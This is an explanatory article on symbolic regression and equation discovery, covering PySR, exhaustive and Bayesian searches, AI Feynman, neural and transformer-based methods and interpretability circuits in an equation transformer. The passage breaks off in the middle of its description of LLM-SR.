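# Symbolic regression and automated equation discovery: when machines find compact laws, and whether neural networks have them

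## What is symbolic regression, and what counts as finding a law?

Symbolic regression is the automated search for a short formula that fits a set of data. The user supplies measurements, such as planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods, and an operator library, which is the list of operations and functions a formula may contain (+, ×, powers, sin, exp and so on). A program tries formulas built from those pieces and reports short ones that fit well. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program, and lists uses of it in work on cloud cover, international trade and the sources of gravitational waves.

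In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula and the computer finds only the numbers in it. Someone who chooses a straight line, y = mx + b, gets the best m and b but doesn't learn whether a line was a sensible choice. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well as the constants. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, considers this its main advantage, since a form chosen in advance is likely to be suboptimal or wrong. This makes the search much harder. A program can change a constant from 2.1 to 2.2 and check whether the fit improves, but there is no halfway point between + and ×, so most programs combine and mutate candidate formulas, and a few enumerate every formula up to some size.

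### Formulas as trees

"Short" needs a definition, and the usual one comes from drawing the formula as a tree. Operators sit at the branching points, and variables and constants sit at the tips. Here are 2.84 × a and a^1.5:

```
      ×              ^
     / \            / \
  2.84   a         a   1.5
```

An expression's size is the number of nodes in its tree, so both of these have size 3. The count depends somewhat on how you write the formula. The cubic polynomial b₀ + b₁a + b₂a² + b₃a³ has 17 nodes, while the equivalent nested version b₀ + a(b₁ + a(b₂ + a·b₃)) has 13. PySR counts nodes by default but lets the user assign other weights because, according to Cranmer, simplicity depends on the reader. A dilogarithm looks commonplace to a particle physicist but very odd to someone who works on fluids.

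### Kepler's six planets

Johannes Kepler's third law is T = a^1.5, where T is a planet's orbital period in years and a is its distance from the Sun in astronomical units (the Earth's distance is 1). Data from six planets are enough to illustrate all the standard measures.

| | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | Jupiter | Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.387 | 0.723 | 1 | 1.524 | 5.203 | 9.537 |
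| T | 0.241 | 0.615 | 1 | 1.881 | 11.862 | 29.457 |

The most common measure of error is the mean squared error, which here is the average of the squared differences between the planets' predicted and true periods. R² puts this on a fixed scale by dividing the formula's mean squared error by the error from always guessing the average period (about 7.5 years here, which gives an error of 112.5), then subtracting the result from 1. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the formula does no better than guessing the average.

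The table below compares five candidate formulas. The constants in the second, fourth and fifth are those that best fit the six planets. The last column shows each formula's result for Uranus, which was not used in the fitting and has a = 19.19 and a period of 84.0 years.

| Formula | Size | Mean squared error | R² | Period of Uranus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 73.6 | 0.35 | 19.2 |
| T = 2.84a | 3 | 4.38 | 0.96 | 54.6 |
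| T = a^1.5 | 3 | 0.0000101 | 0.9999999 | 84.1 |
| Cubic polynomial | 13 | 0.000115 | 0.999999 | 66 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 21 | 0 | 1 | −595 |

The line T = 2.84a has an R² of 0.96 but predicts that the Earth's year lasts 2.84 years. Saturn and Jupiter dominate the squared errors, so a line can fit those two tolerably and still be very wrong for the inner planets. The cubic has four adjustable constants and still fits about eleven times worse than Kepler's law, which here has none. Its a³ term has a negative coefficient, so the curve eventually bends down and predicts a shorter period for Neptune than for Uranus.

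The table includes a fifth-degree polynomial because a polynomial of degree N − 1 can pass exactly through any N points, provided no two share the same input. Desmond uses this fact to show why accuracy alone cannot pick a formula. The polynomial fits the six planets with zero error but predicts a period of minus 595 years for Uranus.

### Choosing among the good candidates

Programs therefore track accuracy and size together. A formula is on the accuracy–size front, also called the Pareto front, if no other candidate is more accurate without being larger. T = a is on the front because no other candidate is as small. T = a^1.5 is on it too. The line T = 2.84a is not, because a^1.5 is the same size and has a far smaller error. The cubic is also excluded, since it is larger and less accurate than a^1.5. The fifth-degree polynomial is on the front because its error is zero, so no candidate can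 be more accurate.

So the front narrows the choice without making it. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022), point out that every formula on it is optimal by the stated criteria, which leaves someone who wants a single equation without guidance. PySR's answer is a selection score, which Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, write out. Going along the front from each formula to the next larger one:

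score = −(change in the logarithm of the error) / (change in size)

From T = a to T = a^1.5, the natural logarithm of the mean squared error falls from 4.30 to −11.51 while the size grows by 2 nodes, so the score is 15.81 / 2, or about 7.9. The cubic would score −0.24 against a^1.5 because its error is higher despite ten extra nodes. The fifth-degree polynomial has zero error in exact arithmetic, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its score would be infinite. On a real computer, rounding leaves an error of perhaps 10⁻²⁸, which brings its score down to about 3, so Kepler's law, T = a^1.5, has the highest score.

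That result is reassuring, but the rule behind it has no deep justification. Suppose the operator library had no powers and the only candidates were T = a, T = 2.84a and the cubic. The straight line would score 1.41 and the cubic 1.05, so the line would rank first, although the cubic's error is about 38,000 times smaller. Desmond objects to such scores on principle, comparing them to inventing a trade-off between fit and number of parameters without knowing that Bayesian statistics already supplies one.

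His alternative is description length, the number of bits needed to state the formula plus the number needed to state the data given the formula. This is written L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis and D the data. A formula with k nodes drawn from n different symbols takes k·log₂(n) bits, plus bits for its constants. A constant takes more bits the larger it is and the more precisely the data determine it. L(D|H) measures the misfit and equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the observed data.

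Suppose the periods are accurate to about 0.005 years. Then a^1.5 needs 4.8 bits for its three nodes, roughly 14 for the exponent and 1.7 for its misfit (beyond what a perfect fit would need), or about 20 bits in total. The fifth-degree polynomial has no misfit, but its 21 nodes need 42 bits before counting any of its six constants. For T = 2.84a, the misfit alone takes around 760,000 bits. Because accuracy and size are both measured in bits, we can reject the polynomial, even though it passes through every point, because it needs more bits in total than a^1.5. The choice still isn't automatic, because someone has to supply the noise level and Desmond shows that the number of bits per symbol amounts to a prior belief about which formulas are likely, which another user could reasonably set differently.

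### Predicting, recovering, explaining

Saying that a program "found a law" can mean different things. The weakest claim is that the formula predicts held-out data, meaning observations not used in the fitting, as with Uranus above. A stronger claim is exact recovery, which means that the program returned a formula algebraically equivalent to the one that generated the data, within the test's tolerance. Testers can check for exact recovery only on known-law problems, where they know the generating formula and hide it from the program. On black-box datasets, where nobody knows a correct formula, they can score only the predictions.

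A formula can score almost perfectly on predicting planets' orbital periods and still be far from Kepler's law. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) ran 25 methods on scientific datasets that included Kepler's six planets. Of the formulas on the resulting Pareto front, the one nearest to the true law in size and accuracy was T = 1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, with an R² of 1.00. Because tanh levels off, this formula sets a maximum orbital period, however distant the planet. For the six periods used here, that maximum would be about 37 years, less than half the true period of Uranus. The held-out test was unlikely to reveal this because it used a quarter of the six rows, which is only one or two planets.

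Aldeia and colleagues made Kepler's law harder to find by standardising all their data first, subtracting the average from each variable and dividing by its spread. The law then needs a shift inside the power, a shift outside it and a scale factor, which takes it from three nodes to nine, against ten for the tanh curve. Cranmer's own test counted the law as recovered if the true expression appeared anywhere on the front. PySR recovered it in five runs out of five and a program called DSR in four. Four other programs never did, although one of them, Operon, came within a constant factor every time. (Cranmer wrote PySR, and he says he was more likely to have it running smoothly than programs he knew less well.) On *ERBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that scores recovery strictly, PySR scores about 30% and five other methods score near zero.

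Explaining a regularity is different from describing it, and no benchmark score measures explanation. Langley and Zytkow, two pioneers of machine discovery, used gases as an example. The ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related, while the kinetic theory explains why by treating the gas as many colliding balls. They saw a continuum between description and explanation and placed their own programs at the descriptive end. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar distinction between phenomenological equations, which summarise regularities and predict, and mechanistic ones, which connect to the entities and causes that produce the regularity. Kepler's law, T = a^1.5, is phenomenological, and Newton's mechanics later explained it. A program that recovered the equation perfectly would still not explain why planets obey it.

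### From BACON to Eureqa

The first well-known program of this kind dates from the 1970s. Patrick Langley's *BACON* (1977) described a system meant to find simple empirical laws like those of the early physicists, and his follow-up, *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reported versions of the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law. The program relied on a few rules of thumb about trends and constancies, which we can apply by hand to the six planets from Mercury to Saturn. Distance (a) and period (T) rise together, so we take the ratio a/T. This falls as a rises (1.61 for Mercury, 0.32 for Saturn), so we multiply it by a to get a²/T. That rises (0.62 to 3.09) while a/T falls, so we multiply these two and get a³/T², which is between 0.998 and 1.001 for every planet. *Prediction and Inference* (2024) fairly objects that the program was given distances and periods, whereas Kepler had a list of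 positions in the sky as seen from the Earth and had to work out that distance and period were the quantities to compare.

BACON's rules suited tidy data and a limited range of laws. In the early 1990s John Koza popularised genetic programming, which mutates and recombines a population of candidate formulas or programs and keeps the better ones. Genetic programming assumes much less than BACON about the form of the answer, and most symbolic regression programs today are based on it. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell published *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* and released Eureqa, a free program that let people apply the method to noisy measurements without writing their own search. More than 80,000 users downloaded it. Eureqa later became a commercial product and, by Cranmer's account, fell out of common use in the sciences. PySR, first released in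 2020, is one of several open-source programs that replaced it.

### Why people who study neural networks care

A neural network is also a formula fitted to data, but a very large one. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable constants called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's errors are small. This is ordinary regression as described above, because a person fixes the form in advance and the computer finds the constants.

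The transformer is the network design behind most current language models, which are networks trained to predict text, usually the next token. Tokens are the small pieces into which the text is cut. A transformer alternates layers that move information between token positions with layers that process each position separately. Tan and colleagues experimented on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 such pairs of layers and roughly 1.5 billion weights. Drawn as a tree, this model would have billions of nodes. It predicts text well, but nobody can tell how it does so by reading the weights.

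Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network by the computations its internal parts perform. Symbolic regression interests them because it turns data into formulas compact enough for a person to read, and its results can be checked against known laws. Tan and colleagues take their standard from physics, where F = ma is useful partly because it leaves out drag and relativity. Their method, symbolic distillation, records the inputs and outputs of one component of a trained network and runs PySR on the pairs. A short formula that fits the pairs may be what the component computes, or it may fit them only by coincidence.

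## How do evolutionary, exhaustive and Bayesian searches work?

A search program has the same difficulty with planets' periods as with a network's activations: there are far too many formulas to try. We can count them. Take a tree with n operators that each join two things, such as + or ×. It has n + 1 tips. The number of possible shapes is the nth Catalan number, which is 2 for n = 2 (because (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) are different trees), 42 for n = 5 and 16,796 for n = 10. Each branching point can hold any of b operators and each tip any of L variables or constants, so

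number of trees = Catalan(n) × bⁿ × Lⁿ⁺¹

With four operators and three symbols for the tips, there are 36 trees with one operator, about 31 million with five and 3 × 10¹⁵ with ten. A computer checking a million trees a second would take about 99 years to get through the ten-operator trees. Each further operator multiplies the work by roughly 40. Many of these trees are the same formula written differently, like x + y and y + x, but removing the duplicates doesn't stop the exponential growth.

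Breaking a problem into parts makes the search much smaller. Tan and colleagues consider a law that applies one function to the output of another, with N candidates for each function. Searching for the whole law at once means testing N² combinations. Someone who can observe the inner function's output can fit the two functions separately and test only 2N candidates. If N is 31 million, that is 62 million candidates instead of about 10¹⁵. This is one reason they fit formulas to the components of a neural network rather than directly to the raw data.

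### What the hardness proof covers

Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that a fast algorithm for every symbolic regression problem would also give fast algorithms for a large class of other problems, many of which have resisted decades of attempts. ("Fast" means that the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem.)

Their proof translates a puzzle called unbounded subset sum into symbolic regression. One example of the puzzle is to make exactly 29 by adding 6s, 10s and 15s, which is impossible. This becomes a dataset with a single row, x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10, x₃ = 15 and y = 29, and the only operator allowed is +. Every formula is then a sum such as x₁ + x₁ + x₃, so a formula with zero error exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A second version of the proof allows constants, and adds a row of zeros to force any added constant to be zero.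 *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion from a problem about finding trees in directed graphs.

This proof concerns the worst case. It shows that no algorithm can be both fast and always right, unless a great many problems thought to be hard turn out to be easy. Subset sum is easy when the numbers are small, and the hard puzzles need many large ones. The proof doesn't establish Cranmer's claim that discovering empirical relationships is NP-hard even for low-dimensional data, because it turns every number in the puzzle into another input variable. A low-dimensional problem such as Kepler's law has only one input. Virgolin and Pissis also ask only for the lowest error on the training data, with no penalty for a formula's size and no test on new data. Only experiments can show how often a particular program misses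 the kind of formula that scientists look for.

### Genetic programming, step by step

Genetic programming gives up on covering the whole space and relies on small improvements accumulating. PySR works as follows, using the default settings that Cranmer listed in 2023:

1. PySR creates 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes, such as x + 3.2.
2. It draws 12 formulas at random from one population and holds a tournament. The formula with the best score wins with probability 0.9. Otherwise PySR removes it and repeats the draw among the rest, so the runner-up wins about 9% of the time.
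3. It copies the winner and mutates the copy. It might rescale a constant, swap an operator for another with the same number of arguments, insert a node, replace a whole branch with one variable or constant, or throw the formula away and start with a new one.
4. About once in every hundred rounds, it uses crossover instead: it takes two tournament winners and exchanges a branch of one for a branch of the other.
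5. The new formula replaces the oldest member of the population.
6. After 300,000 such rounds, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and fits their constants.
7. Formulas then migrate. Each member of a population has a 5% chance of giving way to one of the best formulas found so far anywhere, and a 5% chance of giving way to one of the best from the other populations.

Then the cycle starts again from the tournaments.

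Several of these choices help stop the search from settling too early. Replacing the oldest formula rather than the worst prevents one early success from filling the population with its descendants. The tournament score multiplies a formula's error by a penalty that rises when the population has recently held many formulas of the same size, which helps keep both small and large formulas in the population. PySR also accepts some mutations that make the fit worse, using simulated annealing. A "temperature" T falls from 1 to 0 during each cycle, and the chance of accepting a mutation that raises the error by Δ is exp(−Δ/0.1T), before an adjustment for size. A mutation that raises the error by 0.1 is accepted 37% of the time at T = 1, but only about once in 22,000 attempts at T = 0.1.

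The program simplifies formulas only occasionally because a useless formula can be an intermediate step toward a useful one. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which equals zero. Changing a single x turns it into x·x − x·y, but the program couldn't make that change if it had already simplified the formula to zero.

### One formula, two mutations

Suppose PySR is looking for Kepler's law in the six planets' data and one of its starting formulas is a + 3.2. Two operator swaps take it here:

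```
     +              ×              ^
    / \     →      / \     →      / \
   a  3.2         a  3.2         a  3.2

 error 55       error 7.0     error 300,000
```

The errors are mean squared errors. Changing + to × clearly reduces the error. Changing × to ^ produces the correct form, a power of the distance, but makes the error about 43,000 times larger because the exponent is still 3.2 when it should be 1.5. PySR scores a mutation with its current constants, so it would reject this one. The power law would beat a × 3.2 only if its exponent were between about 1.4 and 1.58.

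With 40,000 formulas, at least one other copy will probably fall in that range by chance. This is common when a formula has one constant and much rarer when it has seven.

### Fitting the constants

The remedy is to fit a formula's constants before judging it. PySR does this by default with BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that follows the slope of the error downhill, builds up an estimate of the curvature as it goes, and stops when the slope is close to zero.

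Operon, another genetic programming system, uses the Levenberg–Marquardt method for nonlinear least squares, which exploits the fact that the error is a sum of squares. At the current constants, the method replaces the formula with a linear approximation of how the predictions respond to small changes in those constants. Ordinary linear regression then gives the exact best change for that approximation. The method makes the change and repeats the process from the new constants, taking shorter steps when the approximation is poor. For a^3.2 and the six planets, six full steps move the exponent to 2.8, 2.3, 2.0, 1.7, 1.53 and finally 1.50. The error falls from 300,000 to about 0.00001, and a formula that was likely to be discarded is now the best in the population.

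Both methods can fail when the error has several valleys, since they stop at the bottom of whichever one they started in. Formulas containing sines are especially prone to this, because many wrong frequencies fit the data better than their immediate neighbours do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, measured how often this causes a search to discard a better formula. They used a more careful method to refit the constants of formulas discarded in 129 runs of LLM-SR, a system in which a language model proposes the formulas. On average, 22.16% of the discarded formulas then had a lower error than the formula LLM-SR had ranked above them at the time. The average was 47.81% for materials science problems and 6.39% for physics problems, and the worst single run reached 65.75%.

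The lower errors of the discarded formulas mean that the search often used wrong scores. They don't show that any of these formulas is correct, and some may have had lower errors because they had more constants to adjust, since the comparison doesn't account for size.

Their second experiment tested the fitting alone. They collected 200 formulas that had each improved a real search, set every constant to 1 and gave them to four fitting methods. A method "lost" a formula if its error was more than three times the lowest of the four.

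| Fitting method | Formulas lost | Median time per formula |
|---|---|---|
| BFGS, one starting point | 70.0% | 0.16 s |
| BFGS, several starting points | 54.5% | 0.37 s |
| Wang and colleagues' method, random starting points | 15.0% | 0.96 s |
| Wang and colleagues' full method | 9.5% | 0.57 s |

The optimiser was a variant of BFGS that keeps constants within set limits. Most of the gain comes from fitting the linear constants separately from the nonlinear ones. In a·sin(bx + c) + d, once b and c are fixed, linear regression gives the best a and d exactly, so the optimiser searches over two constants instead of four. The full method also chooses its starting points by how much their predictions differ, because random starting values can be far apart and still describe the same curve, as sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) do.

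When they put this fitter into PySR without changing the rest of the search, including how it proposes formulas, PySR went from finding the right form on about 5 of the 129 problems to 15 (working back from their percentages), which still leaves nearly nine in ten unsolved. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, also found that optimising constants improves predictions but makes runs longer and formulas larger.

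### Trying every formula

When a genetic search finds no good formula, you can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it. The method in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* removes that doubt for small formulas by trying all of them.

The program first lists the possible tree shapes, labelling each node only by its number of arguments (0, 1 or 2). For four nodes, only 4 of the 81 possible lists of labels make a valid tree. It then fills each shape with every suitable combination of operators, variables and constants, and removes duplicates. These include rearrangements like x + θ and θ + x, and pairs such as θx and x/θ, which describe the same set of curves when θ can take any value.

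With one input variable, up to 10 nodes, and a library of +, −, ×, ÷, powers and reciprocals, this produces 5.2 million valid formulas. Only 134,234 are distinct, and 119,861 of those have constants to fit. The program runs BFGS on each of these from up to 30 random starting points, stopping once five attempts agree closely.

According to Desmond, a full run takes about 200 CPU-hours. Because computing time grows exponentially with the number of nodes, he estimates that even far more computing power would raise the limit by only about one node, although he expects a more efficient version of the program to reach about 13. Ten nodes are enough for a power law with a coefficient (5 nodes) and for a standard formula for how dark matter is distributed around a galaxy (9 nodes). Many other laws need more, particularly those with several variables, which the current version can't handle at all.

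An exhaustive search is complete only if the fitting of constants works, so the problem that Wang and colleagues describe applies here too. It should be milder, because a formula with 10 nodes has at most four constants, while the formulas of Wang and colleagues had a median of seven. When Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira repeated the fitting for their 100 best formulas on one dataset, only 1.7% of the attempts ended far from the best result.

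One benefit of exhaustive search is that it doesn't miss small formulas. Desmond describes a test on 100,000 noiseless points from the standard normal distribution. The exhaustive search found y = 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²) at 7 nodes, and those two constants are 1/√(2π) and 1/√e to four decimal places. Operon found the same curve in a longer, 11-node form, while PySR and three other programs found only approximations. Desmond concludes that most symbolic regression algorithms fail even on very simple problems, but one dataset, in a comparison run by the winning program's developers, is weak support for such a broad claim. The example does prove that a good genetic search can miss a 7-node formula in noiseless data.

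The other benefit is a complete ranking. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira applied their program to 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times. In the Friedmann equation, the standard formula from cosmology, the square of the expansion rate is θ₀ + θ₁(1 + z)³, where z is the redshift, a measure of how far back in time we are looking. Nearly 40 formulas beat it on description length. The best was θ(1 + z)², which was rated about 1,240 times as probable. Desmond doesn't take this as evidence against standard cosmology. The two curves are almost the same over the range of the data, and with so few measurements the shorter formula ranks higher. But a cosmologist who had fitted only the Friedmann equation would have seen a good fit and would not have known how many other short formulas fitted about as well.

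### Sampling formulas by probability

That figure of 1,240 is possible because description length can be read as a probability. Bayes' theorem gives

P(f | D) ∝ P(f) × P(D | f)

where f is a formula and D the data. The prior, P(f), is how plausible the formula was before anyone saw the data. P(D | f) is how well it predicts the data, averaged over the possible values of its constants. The result, P(f | D), is the posterior. A difference of one bit in description length corresponds to a factor of two in the posterior, so the gap of more than 22 bits between Kepler's law and the fifth-degree polynomial means odds of at least 4 million to 1.

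Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and colleagues built a search around this idea in *A Bayesian machine scientist to aid in the solution of challenging scientific problems* (2020). They based their prior on about 4,000 formulas from Wikipedia. It assigns each operator a penalty, set so that formulas drawn from the prior contain sums, products, logarithms and other operations about as often as the Wikipedia formulas do. A formula with three nested exponentials therefore has a lower prior probability than a more typical formula, and has to fit the data better to be preferred.

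The averaging over constants is too hard to do exactly, so they approximate it with the Bayesian information criterion, which uses the best-fitting constants and charges for each one. For a formula with p constants and N data points, the quantity to minimise is

(p/2)·log N − log(best likelihood) − log P(f)

The likelihood is the probability of the data given the formula and its constants. This total is again a description length, measured in natural-log units.

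The program can't evaluate every formula, so it moves randomly from one formula's tree to another. At each step, it proposes one of three changes: replacing a node with another that takes the same number of arguments, adding or removing an operator at the top of the tree, or replacing a small piece (at most one operator and its arguments) with another. It always accepts a change that shortens the description, and accepts one that lengthens it by Δ with probability e^(−Δ), apart from a correction for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than the other. For example, it accepts a change that adds 2 units 14% of the time. Several copies of the search run at different temperatures and swap formulas, so that a copy stuck near a mediocre formula can escape.

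This search resembles simulated annealing in PySR, but the temperature of the main walk never falls. As a result, the walk visits each formula in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. The output is a collection of weighted, plausible formulas, so a user can see whether one dominates or twenty are about equally good. However, a finite walk may never reach the best formula, and nothing in its output reliably reveals this. The search also depends on good constants, just as genetic programming does, because a formula with badly fitted constants gets a low likelihood and the walk moves on.

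The prior matters most when data are scarce. Desmond gives an extreme case from the study of cosmic inflation, a burst of expansion in the very early universe. The unknown is a function V(φ) describing the energy of the field φ that drove inflation, and observations supply effectively three numbers. With a prior that counts only symbols, exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) ranks first. Desmond and his collaborators then tried a prior, learned from published theories of inflation, that favors the combinations of operators common in them. With the same data and one choice of operator library, θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²) ranked first instead, and Desmond considers this function more likely to have a physical basis.

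## How do neural networks and language models guide the search?

The searches described so far use little knowledge about formulas. PySR's mutations are random, and the prior in the Bayesian search comes from counting operators in Wikipedia's formulas. Neural networks can supply more guidance. A network fitted to the data can help find how the unknown formula breaks into parts, and a network trained on formulas or scientific text can suggest which formulas to try.

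### AI Feynman: splitting the problem

Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published *AI Feynman* in 2020. Their own illustration is Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / ((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²)

This has nine inputs: G, two masses and six coordinates. It needs eleven operators, and with five operators to choose from and ten symbols for the tips (the nine inputs and the number 2), there are about 3 × 10²⁴ trees of that size. A computer checking a million trees a second would need about 90 billion years. AI Feynman avoids this search as follows:

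1. **Dimensional analysis.** The program uses the units of the inputs to combine them into ratios that have no units. Here it can use a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, and the other four coordinates divided by x₁, which we can call c, d, e and f. It also divides the force by G·m₁²/x₁². The problem is now u = a / ((b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²), with six inputs.
2. **Easy answers.** It tries low-degree polynomials and then every short formula. If one fits, it stops.
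3. **A network.** Otherwise it trains a neural network to predict u from the six inputs. The dataset contains only the combinations that someone measured, but the network gives an estimate for any combination.
4. **Symmetry.** It adds the same amount to c and d. If the network's output stays the same, the formula depends only on c − d. The same test works for e and f, which leaves four inputs: a, b, g = c − d and h = e − f.
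5. **Separability.** It tests whether the formula is a product or a sum of two functions that share no inputs.
6. **Recursion.** If so, it treats each function as a new problem and goes back to step 2.

The separability test needs only four values of u at a time:

| | b = 3, g = 0, h = 0 | b = 3, g = 1, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| a = 3 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

Going from a = 2 to a = 3 multiplies u by 1.5 in both columns, as it must if u is a function of a times a function of everything else. The same change adds 0.25 to u in one column and 0.167 in the other, so u can't be a function of a plus a function of everything else. The program repeats the test at many points and then splits the problem in two. The first part is a straight line in a, and the second is 1/((b − 1)² + g² + h²), which becomes a simple polynomial when the program tries inverting the output.

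This works only if the formula splits and the network is accurate enough to reveal the split. The method also depends on checking whether two numbers are equal, so noise is likely to hurt it. In *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression*, Song, Cai and colleagues (2025) added random noise equal to 10% of the spread of the data, and AI Feynman's recovery rate fell from 53.3% to 0.8%.

### Deep symbolic regression: rewarding the best guesses

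*Deep Symbolic Regression* (2021), by Brenden Petersen and colleagues, describes DSR, one of the programs that Cranmer tested on Kepler's law. DSR trains a recurrent network to write formulas one token at a time. Each token is an operator, a variable or a constant, and operators come before their arguments, so a^1.5 is written as "^, a, constant". The formula is complete when every operator has all its arguments.

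At each step the network gives a probability for every possible token, and the program draws one at random. If the three tokens above have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the network writes this formula 4% of the time. The program draws a batch of formulas, fits their constants with BFGS and gives each a reward:

R = 1 / (1 + root mean squared error / standard deviation of the data)

On the six planets, T = a scores 0.55, T = 2.84a scores 0.84 and T = a^1.5 scores 0.9997. Training then changes the network's weights, θ, to make high-scoring formulas more likely.

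Ordinary reinforcement learning would maximise the average reward, E[R(f)], over the formulas f that the network writes. DSR maximises the average among the best ones only:

J(θ) = E[ R(f) | R(f) ≥ R_ε(θ) ]

R_ε is the reward that only a fraction ε of the formulas reach, and Petersen and colleagues set ε to 5%. In a batch of N formulas, the program discards the worst 95% and follows the gradient

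∇J ≈ (1/εN) · Σ (R(fᵢ) − R_ε) · ∇ log p(fᵢ | θ)

where the sum covers the formulas it kept and p(fᵢ | θ) is the network's probability of writing formula fᵢ. Each kept formula becomes more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the cutoff.

Suppose one network always writes formulas with a reward of 0.7. Another writes the correct formula 5% of the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise writes formulas with a reward of 0.3. The first has the higher average reward (0.7 against 0.335), but the second is more useful because you keep only the best formula. The average over the top 5% is 0.7 for the first network and 1 for the second. Petersen and colleagues train the network to raise this top average, and call the method a risk-seeking policy gradient because it accepts many bad formulas in return for a few excellent ones.

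DSR starts with an untrained network for every dataset, so nothing it learns on one problem helps with the next. Its successor, uDSR, adds genetic programming and a single token that stands for a whole polynomial. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, compared the two on LSR-Synth, a set of 129 problems whose equations mix textbook terms with invented ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least 95% of the predictions were within 1% of the true value. DSR solved none and uDSR solved 25%. However, they limited DSR's formulas to nine tokens, which is probably too few for most of these equations.

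### Transformers trained on made-up formulas

A transformer can learn about formulas in general before it is used on a particular dataset. The training data are easy to generate. A program makes up a random formula and calculates its value at a few hundred points, and the transformer learns to write the formula from those points. In *GenSR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million such pairs. They split each number into a sign, four digits and an exponent, so 0.7895 becomes the three tokens +, 7895 and E-4.

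Two earlier models show the usual ways of handling constants. NeSymReS, by Luca Biggio and colleagues (2021), writes a placeholder for each constant, and the optimization algorithm BFGS fits the values afterwards. E2E, by Pierre-Alexandre Kamienny and colleagues (2022), writes the constants too and uses BFGS only to refine them. Both can propose several candidate equations, but neither learns from how well they fit the data.

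These models do badly on equations unlike those in their training data. On LSR-Synth, Li and colleagues found that the transformers E2E and NeSymReS solved 0.8% and 4.7% of the problems, while PySR solved 33%. They weren't faster either, since PySR averaged 0.21 minutes per problem and E2E 0.43. NeSymReS also struggles with more familiar equations. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) tested it on formulas without constants and found that it reconstructed 61.3% of them, doing worse on logarithms and on longer formulas.

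Part of the problem may be that these models learn to match tokens, but formulas with similar tokens can have very different curves. For example, changing a × 3.2 to a^3.2 alters one token but makes the fit to the six planets far worse. Conversely, cos²x and 1 − sin²x look different but are the same function.

GenSR tries to fix this. Its network, a transformer, turns each formula into a point in a continuous space, and is trained so that nearby points tend to represent formulas with similar structures and, over short distances, similar values. Given a new dataset, the network only proposes a region of the space where the search should start. The program then samples points there, decodes them into formulas, fits the constants, and moves the region toward the points that scored best. It repeats this until the region narrows to one formula.

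### Which parts of the network write "sin"?

An equation transformer produces readable formulas through an opaque process. Van Breda and Acar looked for circuits, sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour, in the half of NeSymReS that reads the data points. The components were attention heads, which move information between positions, and the blocks that process each position separately.

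For sine, the researchers collected 500 formulas that contain it and that NeSymReS reconstructs correctly. They also recorded each component's average activation over 1,000 formulas from the model's training. Replacing a component's activation with this average removes the information it carried about the current dataset. They then used an evolutionary search to look for the smallest set of components that, with all others replaced by their averages, still let the model write "sin" in the right place.

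They required a circuit to pass three tests:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone must perform within 10 percentage points of the full model.
- **Completeness:** when averages replace the circuit and the rest of the model stays intact, the success rate must fall below 25%.
- **Minimality:** removing any single component must make the circuit noticeably worse.

One sine circuit, with 57 components, passed all three tests. "sin" was always among the top three predictions when the circuit ran on its own, and never when the rest of the model ran without it.

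Van Breda and Acar found 28 circuits for eight operators, and 13 passed every test. Some of the failures come from the tests rather than the circuits. Addition is so common in the training data that, even with every component replaced, the model still had + in its top three predictions 99% of the time, so no circuit for addition could pass the completeness test.

The circuits are also large, taking up 40% to 78% of the model. Van Breda and Acar suggest that a vocabulary of only about 20 tokens forces the model to spread each operator over many components. One circuit for logarithms had the right first guess 66% of the time, compared with 31% for the full model, even though a circuit is meant to reproduce the full model's behaviour. Either the components outside the circuit interfere with writing logarithms, or replacing them with averages changed how the model works.

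They also trained small classifiers to identify the operator from a single component's activations, a technique called probing. The classifiers did almost as well on components outside the circuits, so a component can carry information that the model doesn't use. The circuits are better evidence of what the model uses, but they only show which components are involved. We still don't know how those components detect a sine wave in a list of numbers.

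### Language models that propose equations

AI Feynman uses the units of its inputs, but none of these methods can use the fact that a dataset describes, say, a spring with friction. LLM-SR, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues (2025), gives this information to a language model:

1. The prompt describes the problem and its variables and includes some of the best equations so far.
2. The language model writes several new equations as short computer programs, with placeholders for the constants.
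3. An optimiser fits the constants and scores each program.
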